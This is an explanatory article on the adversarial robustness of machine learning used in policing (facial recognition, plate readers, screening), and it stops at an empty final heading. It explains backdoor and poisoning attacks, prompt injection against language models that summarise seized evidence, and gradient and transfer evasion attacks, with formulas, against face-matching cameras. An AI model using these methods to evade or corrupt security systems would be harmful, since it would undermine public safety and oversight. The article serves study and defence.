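# Adversarial machine learning and the trustworthiness of AI systems used in public security

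## Learned systems in policing and border control, and how they are attacked

Police forces, border agencies and site-security teams use machine learning to pick a few people, vehicles, objects or files out of a very large number. Developers train a learned system on examples, such as faces, number plates or X-ray scans, labelled with the right answers. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack and defend such systems.

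A system is trustworthy here to the extent that the people who act on its output, and the people they act against, have good reason to rely on it. Trustworthiness includes reliability (consistent performance under the intended conditions), robustness (performance that holds when conditions change or something disturbs the input) and security (protection against people who try to make the system fail, misuse it or extract information from it). A system can have one of these without the others.

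### The main uses

Face matching software compares a face either with a single photo, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against their passport, or with every face on a list, as in police searches. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes three kinds of search used in England and Wales. Live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera, often mounted on a van, and at least 13 forces have used it. Retrospective facial recognition, which every force uses, compares an image from CCTV, a doorbell or a phone with the custody photos in the Police National Database. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs somebody who cannot or will not give a name and runs the search from a phone app.

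A retrospective facial recognition search returns a ranked list of candidates. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, explains that the list depends on how many top matches the system is set to return and how similar a stored photo must be to be included. People who only look like the suspect can appear on the list. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes arrests of the wrong people after officers treated candidates as probable cause rather than as leads.

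Number-plate readers turn a picture of a plate into a string of characters. The UK police standard *NASPLE v3.5* (2026) defines a "read" as that interpretation plus a time and a place, and police and other agencies share reads through a central system, the *National ANPR Service*. Flock, a US vendor, advertises more than 20 billion reads a month. The Institute for Justice (2026), a US public-interest law firm, calculated that Flock's own accuracy figure of 93% implies that well over a billion of these are wrong. Most of the wrong reads presumably match no listed plate and go unnoticed. CBS News noted that a correct read can also produce a wrong alert if the database entry it matches is wrong. This appears to have happened in Los Angeles, where, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, an audit found that police had investigated 161 people in two months over cars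 that the department's system wrongly listed as stolen.

Object detectors draw a box around each person or bag in a video frame and attach a confidence score. Tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame, so guards can follow one person across a car park or be alerted when someone crosses a fence line. Baggage-screening software marks the parts of an X-ray or CT image that resemble a weapon or an explosive, and a human screener decides whether to open the bag.

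Investigators can search a seized phone or laptop for illegal images by matching each file's digital fingerprint against those of known images, which finds only copies or near-copies. They can also run a classifier, which can find new images but makes mistakes of its own. Language models are the newest of these systems, and some police forces use them to draft incident reports from body-camera audio or to summarise evidence. Their output is prose, usually with no score and no threshold to set, so a reader has to check it against the source material to find errors.

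### From camera to officer

Live facial recognition is the clearest example of how a system produces an alert, because British police forces publish both the procedure and the results. Someone walks into the zone of recognition, the area in front of the camera where faces appear sharp and large enough to use. The software finds the face in the video and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with the template of every photo on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If the highest score exceeds a threshold that the force has chosen in advance, the software sends officers an alert with the camera image and the watchlist photo.

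The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the official vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, calls the human review of an alert "adjudication". An engagement officer, helped where necessary by the system's operator, allows for things like glare or a head covering and decides whether to approach the person. An alert is confirmed as true or false only after officers have dealt with the person face to face.

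The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports figures for each live facial recognition deployment. On 18 March 2026 the force ran the system for five and a quarter hours on the High Road in Wood Green, with a watchlist of 17,338 and a threshold of 0.64. An estimated 31,360 faces passed the cameras, and the software raised 22 alerts. Officers confirmed 19 as true and two as false, and counted one more as true without confirming it. They made ten arrests, recorded one other outcome and took no action on the remaining eleven alerts, at least nine of which they had counted as true.

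Operational records are much better evidence about false alerts than about misses, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure misses, a police force has to put its own staff on a special watchlist, send them through the crowd and count how often the software identifies them.

Plate readers work the same way, but they match a string of characters instead of a face. Carscoops (2026) reported that about seven in ten alerts in Roseville, California, were wrong. Flock blamed older hardware and cameras mounted, at the city's request, higher and farther from traffic than usual. The city said that none of the wrong alerts led to a stop, because its officers must verify each plate first. Carscoops also reported that in Arkansas in February 2026, an officer failed to notice that the camera had misread a plate, and police handcuffed a couple at gunpoint in front of their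 children.

### False matches, missed matches and the threshold

A false match occurs when the software scores two different people, plates or objects as the same, which triggers a false alert. A missed match occurs when the right person is there but the score is too low to trigger an alert.

The false-alert rate is the share of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert. The College of Policing's formula divides false alerts by everyone who passes, which gives almost the same result when few of them are on the list. Its *Key performance metrics* (2022) gives a guideline of 1 false alert in 1,000 or fewer in most scenarios. The hit rate, or true recognition rate, is the share of passes by listed people that produce a correct alert.

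Suppose that a camera scans 100,000 faces, that the software wrongly matches 1 in 10,000, that five wanted people are in the crowd, and that the hit rate is 90%. The 99,995 people who are not wanted produce about 10 false alerts. The five who are produce 4.5 true ones on average. So fewer than a third of the alerts point at the right person, although the software is wrong about only one innocent passer-by in 10,000. Put 50 wanted people in the same crowd and the count becomes 45 true alerts against the same 10 false ones. The software has not changed. (At the College's guideline rate, the same crowd would produce about 100 false alerts.)

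Real deployments show the same effect. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. Of its 2,077 alerts, 2,067 were correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The British Transport Police then scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The two forces had almost the same rate of false alerts per face, but 99.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct and none of the British Transport Police's were. Either very few people on the watchlist walked through those stations or the cameras missed the ones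 who did, and the published count is not enough to tell which.

Short trials are weaker evidence than they seem. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that a Home Office trial of live matching for immigration enforcement scanned about 7,500 faces and produced no incorrect alerts. That result is still consistent with a true incorrect-alert rate as high as about 1 in 2,500 faces, because the sample was so small.

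Changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured this trade-off in one commercial product. It used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. The first three columns below give the laboratory's results, with false-alert rates scaled to a watchlist of 18,000. The last two apply those results to the imaginary crowd of 100,000 with five wanted people.

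| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alert rate | False alerts | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | about 120 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | about 53 | 4.6 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | about 18 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | about 5 | 4.3 |
| 63 | 83.1% | under 1 in 20,000 | fewer than 5 | 4.2 |

Lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 finds, on average, less than half an additional wanted person and produces well over a hundred extra false alerts. The ratio is this high because nearly everyone in the crowd is innocent. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the false-alert rate at threshold 55 is based on only seven false alerts from three volunteers, and the laboratory ran the test against 180,000 photos and then divided the result by ten. Corsight's 55 also can't be compared with the 0.64 in the Metropolitan Police log, because scores aren't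 equivalent between products.

The threshold also affects who is wrongly flagged. At 50, with the 18,000-photo watchlist, the National Physical Laboratory put the false-alert rate for Black women at 0.267%, or about 1 in 375, while no white volunteer set off a false alert. At 55 the differences were no longer statistically significant, but seven alerts are too few for that to be very reassuring. BBC News reported in *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* that eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds; the force pointed to the very small sample.

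The right setting depends on the use. Baggage screening tolerates many false alarms because missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily. At a passport gate, a false match is the worse error because it lets an impostor into the country, while a missed match sends the rightful holder to a staffed desk.

### Where attacks strike

All of these errors are unintentional. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard guide to deliberate attacks, which it sorts partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, but not ordinary inaccuracy or conventional hacking. An example of such hacking is breaking into a police database and adding a plate to the stolen-car list,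 which causes a false alert without interfering with the model.

Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples or tampers directly with the model's parameters. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged, so those checks can easily miss it. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, which is realistic when someone else does the labelling. A police force loads its face watchlist after the model has been trained, so a false photo on the watchlist misleads the search without poisoning the model.

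A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. During training, the attacker teaches the model to link this trigger with a particular answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is the only class of attack in the literature that requires control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. When a police force buys a finished model, the supplier and those who provide the supplier's data and code have the most opportunity to plant a backdoor.

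In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained system in use, without changing the model itself. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the classic version, the change is too small for a person looking at the picture to notice. In the physical world, the attacker has to alter an object, a garment or a face, and the alteration must still work when the distance, angle and light change. Biometrics has two related kinds of attack. A presentation attack shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a mask or a printed photo. A morphing attack blends two people's faces into one document photo, so that both can pass as the document's holder.

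Theft also happens at this stage. By sending a model many queries and studying the answers, an attacker may be able to build a working imitation of it (model extraction), find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) or recover some of that data. If the model was trained on custody photos or victims' images, membership inference and data recovery would be harmful in themselves. Model extraction is more often a step towards another attack, because an attacker with a good imitation can use it to practise evasion in private.

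Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, which receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text. An attacker hides an instruction in a document, message or web page that the model will later process, and the model follows it. When a model automatically summarises a suspect's seized messages, the suspect has written part of its input.

### Threat models

The claim that a system "can be attacked" means very little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It should also state what resources the attack requires.

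Attackers have different goals. Someone on a watchlist who wants to avoid detection needs only to push one score below the threshold. Someone who wants the system to flag another person, or who wants to pass as that person at a border gate, has to push the score for a particular identity above the threshold, which is usually harder. A third kind of attacker wants to trigger so many alerts, regardless of whom they name, that operators fall behind or stop trusting them. In NIST's terms, the first two violate integrity, meaning that the output serves the attacker's purpose. The third is closest to an attack on availability, though the software may keep working normally while its operators cannot keep up.

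No threshold setting protects a force against all three attackers. Lowering the threshold makes the system harder to evade but easier to flood with false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. The measured hit rates also do not apply to people trying to evade recognition. Volunteers in the Corsight test were told to walk normally and not to look down at their phones, so the 89% figure is for people who are not hiding. Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack causes the intended error, is likewise specific to that error. A high rate for evading recognition is weak evidence of how often an attacker could pass as a chosen person.

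Access means what the attacker can control or query. Vassilev and colleagues list control over the training data, labels, model, source code and inputs, as well as query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Most people who pass a police camera control only their own appearance.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its design and parameters, and can calculate which change to the input moves the score fastest. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume they do because a defence that withstands the worst case should withstand weaker attacks. The strictest tests use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence too. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for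 instance when the attacker knows the design but not the parameters.

The NIST taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to any ordinary user, and it reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Such attacks suit a cloud service better than a police van. Each walk past the van gives an attacker at most one weak signal, whether an officer approaches, and a thousand passes would be impractical.

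The more plausible route is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, designs a white-box attack on it, and tries that attack on the real target. This often works, apparently because different models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between categories. Success depends on the target's vulnerability and the substitute's complexity. Attackers presumably also benefit when police forces share a supplier. The ten live facial recognition vans that police in England received in August 2025 run the same algorithm as the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, according to *Police use of facial recognition*, so an attack that worked on one of these systems would have a fair chance against the others.

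Attackers choose among these methods according to the resources each requires. Poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires a way into the training process, although researchers have shown that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public data that developers collect from the internet. White-box evasion requires a copy of the model and some expertise. Keeping one's head down requires no money, access or expertise. In the Corsight evaluation, the laboratory deliberately excluded this tactic by measuring accuracy only on the faces that the system processed.

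## Why a small deliberate change can defeat an accurate model

White-box evasion depends on calculating which small change to the input moves the model's score the most. This is easiest for a linear model, which already shows most of the effect.

### The linear argument

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a greyscale picture, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, scaled here to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the score is

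w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the model reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε (epsilon). To increase the score, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total is

largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

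A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so n is 10,000. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The deliberate change shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, each one still moves the score by 0.0001, but most of these movements cancel out, and the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The deliberate change therefore moves the score 100 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. With a million inputs, the factor would be 1,000.

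A model can cope well with random camera noise and still fail against an attacker who changes every pixel by the same amount as the noise did. A shift of 1.0 in the model's score changes the answer only if the score was already within 1.0 of the threshold.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets out this argument and tests it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. The paper also tests whether training a neural network on randomly disturbed digits protects it. Networks trained this way still misclassified 86% to 90% of the deliberately altered digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

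### Gradient attacks on neural networks

A neural network has many layers and no single list of weights that applies to every picture, so the attacker needs the slope of the network's output at the particular picture being altered. The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓJ, is a list of n slopes, one for each input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. After developers have trained the network by adjusting θ to reduce the loss, an attacker adjusts x to increase the loss without changing θ.

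Over a short distance, the loss behaves roughly like a linear score with these slopes as its weights, so the attacker can use the same recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered input, and "sign" replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative one with −1. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation per picture. With ε set to 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, the error rate was 87% with ε set to 0.1.

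A single step assumes that the slopes stay the same all the way, which they usually don't. The repeated version takes shorter steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here x₀ is the original picture, xₜ is the picture after t steps, and α is the step length. The projection Π limits each pixel's total change to at most ε and keeps all values between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits the iterative extension to a 2016 paper by Kurakin and others. Researchers usually call the projected form projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it performs gradient ascent here.

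A search for an adversarial example for a picture can miss one that exists, so accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on the true figure, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker reduces the loss for that answer instead of increasing the loss for the right one. In face matching, the attacker can use the similarity score in place of the loss, lowering the score to evade recognition or raising it to impersonate someone.

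### Patterns that have to pass through a camera

Someone walking past a police camera cannot set individual pixels, and distance, angle, blur and light will alter the pixel values by far more than 0.01, differently in every frame. In principle, an attacker can deal with this by designing one pattern for many views at once, choosing the pattern δ (delta) that maximises

the average of J(θ, v(x + δ), y) over many views v

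where each v is a simulated way of photographing the scene, for example from farther off or in dimmer light. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, cite earlier work in which such examples kept working as viewpoint, orientation and scale changed.

If brightening a spot raises the loss in one view and lowers it in another, the effects cancel, so the attacker can use only effects that the views share. The pattern also covers only part of the picture. In the linear model, if it covers 500 of the 10,000 inputs, each of them has to change by 0.2 instead of 0.01 to shift the score by 1.0. This is presumably why printed patterns tend to be bold and easy to see. Their success rate has to be measured, since the simulated views may not match what a real camera records.

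### Why trained networks have this weakness

The formulas can be used to find adversarial examples, but they don't explain why networks that do well on ordinary pictures have so many of them. Researchers still disagree about why.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this weakness to networks being nearly linear. Designers prefer components that respond in almost straight lines because they are easier to train, and small changes to the input add up through such components much as they do in a linear model. When the researchers changed an image of a digit steadily in the gradient-sign direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and it gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a strict version of this account. Many networks are exactly linear in pieces, with different effective weights in each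 piece. Under the strict version, an original picture and its altered copy should lie in the same piece, but they lay in different ones, and the network was less linear in the attack direction than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version. The attack can still work without exact linearity because it only needs a wrong answer's score to keep rising, even if the rate changes many times.

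*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with randomly chosen weights. It proves that a single gradient step reverses such a network's yes-or-no answer with a probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step is about 1/√n of the input's length, up to a constant factor. This works because the output starts close to zero and the gradient is reasonably steep and nearly constant nearby, so a short step in the right direction changes the output's sign. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much and smooth components, which excludes the popular ReLU. Because the result holds for untrained networks, bad training data cannot be the whole explanation. However, an untrained network recognises nothing, and a trained face matcher may behave differently.

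Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, apply similar reasoning to the inside of the network. Networks can represent more features than they have units by letting the features overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many of them together. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether training against attacks reduced the overlap, and they had to measure the overlap indirectly.

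Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the cause lies in the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the right label, and robustly useful if it stays correlated after an attacker makes the worst permitted change, so a very useful feature can be not robust at all.

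In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training picture so that a standard network put it in a different, randomly chosen category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. A new network trained on this set got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures right, where guessing would get 10%. The invisible changes must have carried real information about the categories. Some visible information could have leaked into the new labels, so the researchers ran a second version in which every category always turned into the same other one, which made the visible features point to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

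This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran built some that contain no useful features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of trained weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible features are useful in general. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good all-purpose representations from them alone. Even so, the two explanations are reasonably compatible, since near-linearity explains how small changes add up and invisible features explain why the slopes point where they do.

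### What high-dimensional geometry implies

To investigate whether any classifier could avoid the problem, Gilmer and colleagues invented a task with no hidden features, telling whether a point in 500-dimensional space lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. A gradient search still found errors, on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

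"Adversarial Spheres" tests models on telling apart points from two spheres, one inside the other. It proves that the closeness of errors to correctly classified points has little to do with the network. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers more than a tiny share of it. If a model of any kind misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error cannot be much more than a tenth of the radius. The theorem applies only when the data are spread evenly over a sphere and the model makes some errors. A simpler network with unlimited training data learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

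Real pictures are not spread evenly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was 6.59 away on average. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. So for digits, at least, geometry does not prevent a network from being far more robust than that one.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a more general result. They treat a picture with n pixel values as a point in an n-dimensional cube and take a category to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random picture from this category is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a misclassified picture, with a probability of at least

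1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

In this formula, ε is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, not a limit on each pixel. U is the category's peak density compared with pictures in which every pixel is independent noise. If U is 1, the guaranteed probability is 99.97% at a distance of 1, which is the distance between the original and altered pictures in the 10,000-pixel example. But a category with a U of 1 looks like television static. Once U passes about 3,400, the formula guarantees nothing at that distance, and U is presumably far higher for real photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are alike. At larger distances, the guarantee holds for much larger values of U. The guarantee is much weaker when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the gradient attacks above. The paper concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed because the answer depends on the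 data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that because people recognise pictures despite small changes, robust classification must be possible for at least some natural data. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the pictures of at least one category are concentrated in a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. One does exist if each category is concentrated in its own tiny part, well separated from the others. The proof does not give a general method for finding that classifier.

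Existing networks seem to have large categories. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the inputs a standard network assigned to a category with over 90% confidence occupied about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, whereas real photographs in a category occupied 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to every possible picture, so a small change is enough to make the network classify a picture of a dog as a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had categories with fewer dimensions, though even the best still had about 250. This is a correlation, and training for robustness might shrink the categories as a side effect.

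### Why attacks transfer

Transfer attacks work more often than one would expect between two models trained separately. The linear example shows how little the two need to have in common. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's for only 60% of the inputs. Then 6,000 of the attacker's changes push the target's score in the intended direction and 4,000 push it back. The net shift is 0.2, which is a fifth of the full effect but 20 times the typical random shift.

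According to Goodfellow and colleagues, models trained for the same task end up with similar weights because they all learn the same thing. The researchers designed attacks on one network and tested them on a much simpler, nearly linear model. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third model, built to respond far less linearly, gave the same wrong digit as the network in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

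Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared invisible features. To test this, they trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made by attacking a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Attacks that exploit a flaw specific to one network's weights should transfer badly. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

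A substitute model trained on similar faces for a similar purpose should therefore be more useful to an attacker than one that only shares the target's architecture.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

If some of a network's accuracy comes from fragile features, making the network robust should reduce its accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so an accurate classifier will use it. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label,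 a small change compared with the noise, makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time.

Any classifier that is more than 95% accurate, however clever, has to follow the weak features in at least some of the cases where the strong one is wrong. An attacker can make an ordinary case look just like one of those, so that the classifier gets it wrong. According to the theorem, a classifier that is wrong on a share δ of normal inputs is right on at most 19δ of attacked ones. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate on normal inputs, and at most 76% for one that is 96% accurate. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate on both normal and attacked inputs, so robustness here lowers normal accuracy by less than five percentage points.

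Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures differ from Tsipras's task, where the categories overlap enough for an attacker to turn a typical member of one into a typical member of the other. They measured the gap between the closest pictures from different categories in four standard datasets. Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the gap was at least three times the usual size of an attack. They proved that whenever the gap is more than twice the attack size, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. This classifier picks the category that has the possible member closest to the picture, so building it would require knowing every possible member of each category. Their datasets also contained digits and everyday objects rather than blurred faces from CCTV, where two people can look very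 alike.

Such a classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and perfect ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, yet learning to be robust takes more data. Two theorems from October 2026 differ on how much a classifier loses when it is made robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, show that if the classifier is flexible enough to draw any boundary between two categories, robustness against changes of size ε moves the boundary away from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to ε, or to √ε for less regular boundaries. Robustness to small attacks therefore shifts the boundary only slightly, though the size of the shift isn't the same as the number of extra mistakes.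 *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that training on attacked examples can reduce accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, or not at all, depending on one parameter of an artificial task.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds that the robust models are still substantially less accurate, especially on harder datasets, although the gap has narrowed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes to reduce the gap by requiring robustness to most small changes instead of all of them. That makes sense for accidental disturbances but is much less useful against an attacker, who will look for the changes that still fool the model.

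### From the theorems to a police camera

None of these results proves that anyone can attack a given police system in practice. The linear bound is exact only for a linear score, and only if the attacker knows the weights and controls every pixel. The geometric theorems show that a misclassified picture exists nearby, but not that an attacker can find it or produce it with clothing or make-up. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general. The theorems also depend on how the pictures are distributed, which nobody knows for faces outside a railway station.

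The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also fits watchlists poorly. It applies only to a category that takes up no more than half of all possible inputs, and in a live facial recognition system "no match" probably takes up far more than that. The theorem might then imply that a matching face is close to a non-matching one, which would help someone trying to avoid recognition. It would imply nothing about whether a stranger's face is close to a match, as an impostor would need it to be.

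The reassuring theorems have the same limits. Yang and colleagues, and Pal and colleagues, prove that robust classifiers exist for certain kinds of data, but their proofs do not establish whether the particular trained model a police force buys is robust.

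## Why security is assessed separately from reliability and robustness

Before a police force relies on a trained model, somebody has to measure how often it is wrong, which depends on who or what chooses the inputs. A reliability test uses inputs from normal use. In a robustness test, the tester alters those inputs in ways listed beforehand, such as adding blur or fog. In a security test, an opponent chooses the inputs after studying the system.

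### Three measurements of error

Let f(x) be the model's answer to an input x, and let y be the right answer. Ordinary error is the average error on expected inputs:

E₁ = P[f(x) ≠ y]

where P is the probability for an input taken at random from normal use. To measure disturbance error, the tester lists k disturbances, c₁ to cₖ, applies each one to the inputs and averages the results:

E₂ = (P[f(c₁(x)) ≠ y] + … + P[f(cₖ(x)) ≠ y]) / k

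Opponent error is the probability that the attacker has at least one way to succeed:

E₃ = P[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in A(x)]

Here A(x) is the set of inputs that the threat model allows the attacker to substitute for x, such as every picture within a distance ε of x. The formulas for disturbance error and opponent error assume that the substitution does not change the correct answer, so a blurred or altered photo of a person is still a photo of that person.

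Suppose the threat model allows 1,000 versions of each picture and the AI model gets exactly one of them wrong. A tester who picks versions at random will measure an error rate of about 0.1%. An attacker who knows the model can always find the version it gets wrong, so the error rate against that attacker is 100%.

Random sampling estimates ordinary error and disturbance error well. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 random pictures wrong, its true error rate is very probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Opponent error is measured by searching for adversarial examples. Searches miss some of them, so the measured rate is only a lower limit, and a better attack can raise it.

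Disturbance error also depends on which disturbances the tester thought to list. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an image network on pictures with heavy random noise. The network got 57% of them right when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% when they used noisy copies saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. A tester who listed noise but not noise followed by compression would have missed this drop, and most police video is compressed in some way.

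### Three checkpoints

Imagine a site with three checkpoints, each with a camera that should recognise people on a list of banned visitors. Each camera misses 1% of them, at random and independently of the others. The chance that a banned visitor gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that the visitor wears a pattern designed to defeat the cameras, which works 60% of the time at each checkpoint. If its failures are still independent, the chance is

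0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

or 21.6%. The pattern makes a miss at one checkpoint 60 times as likely, but it makes a miss at all three 216,000 times as likely.

Independence is also a much less plausible assumption when someone is deliberately trying to evade the cameras. If the three cameras run the same software and share the weakness that the pattern exploits, a pattern that gets past the first will probably get past the others. Suppose that it beats each later checkpoint 90% of the time after beating the one before. The chance of passing all three is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%. If passing the first checkpoint guarantees passing the rest, the chance is 60%, the upper limit, because nobody can pass all three more often than they pass the first. In that case, the second and third checkpoints add no protection against this attacker, although they still greatly reduce random misses.

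The figure can also be lower than 21.6% if what fools one checkpoint tends to fail at the next, for instance because a guard at the second notices a strange pattern on someone's face. This is a reason to use different kinds of checks rather than three copies of one.

An attacker can also come back. If guards only turn away people the cameras recognise, three attempts, each with a 21.6% chance of success, give a 52% chance of getting in at least once. If guards detain those people instead, each attempt becomes much riskier for the attacker, and testing the model alone will not measure that difference.

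### Plate readers that fail with no attacker present

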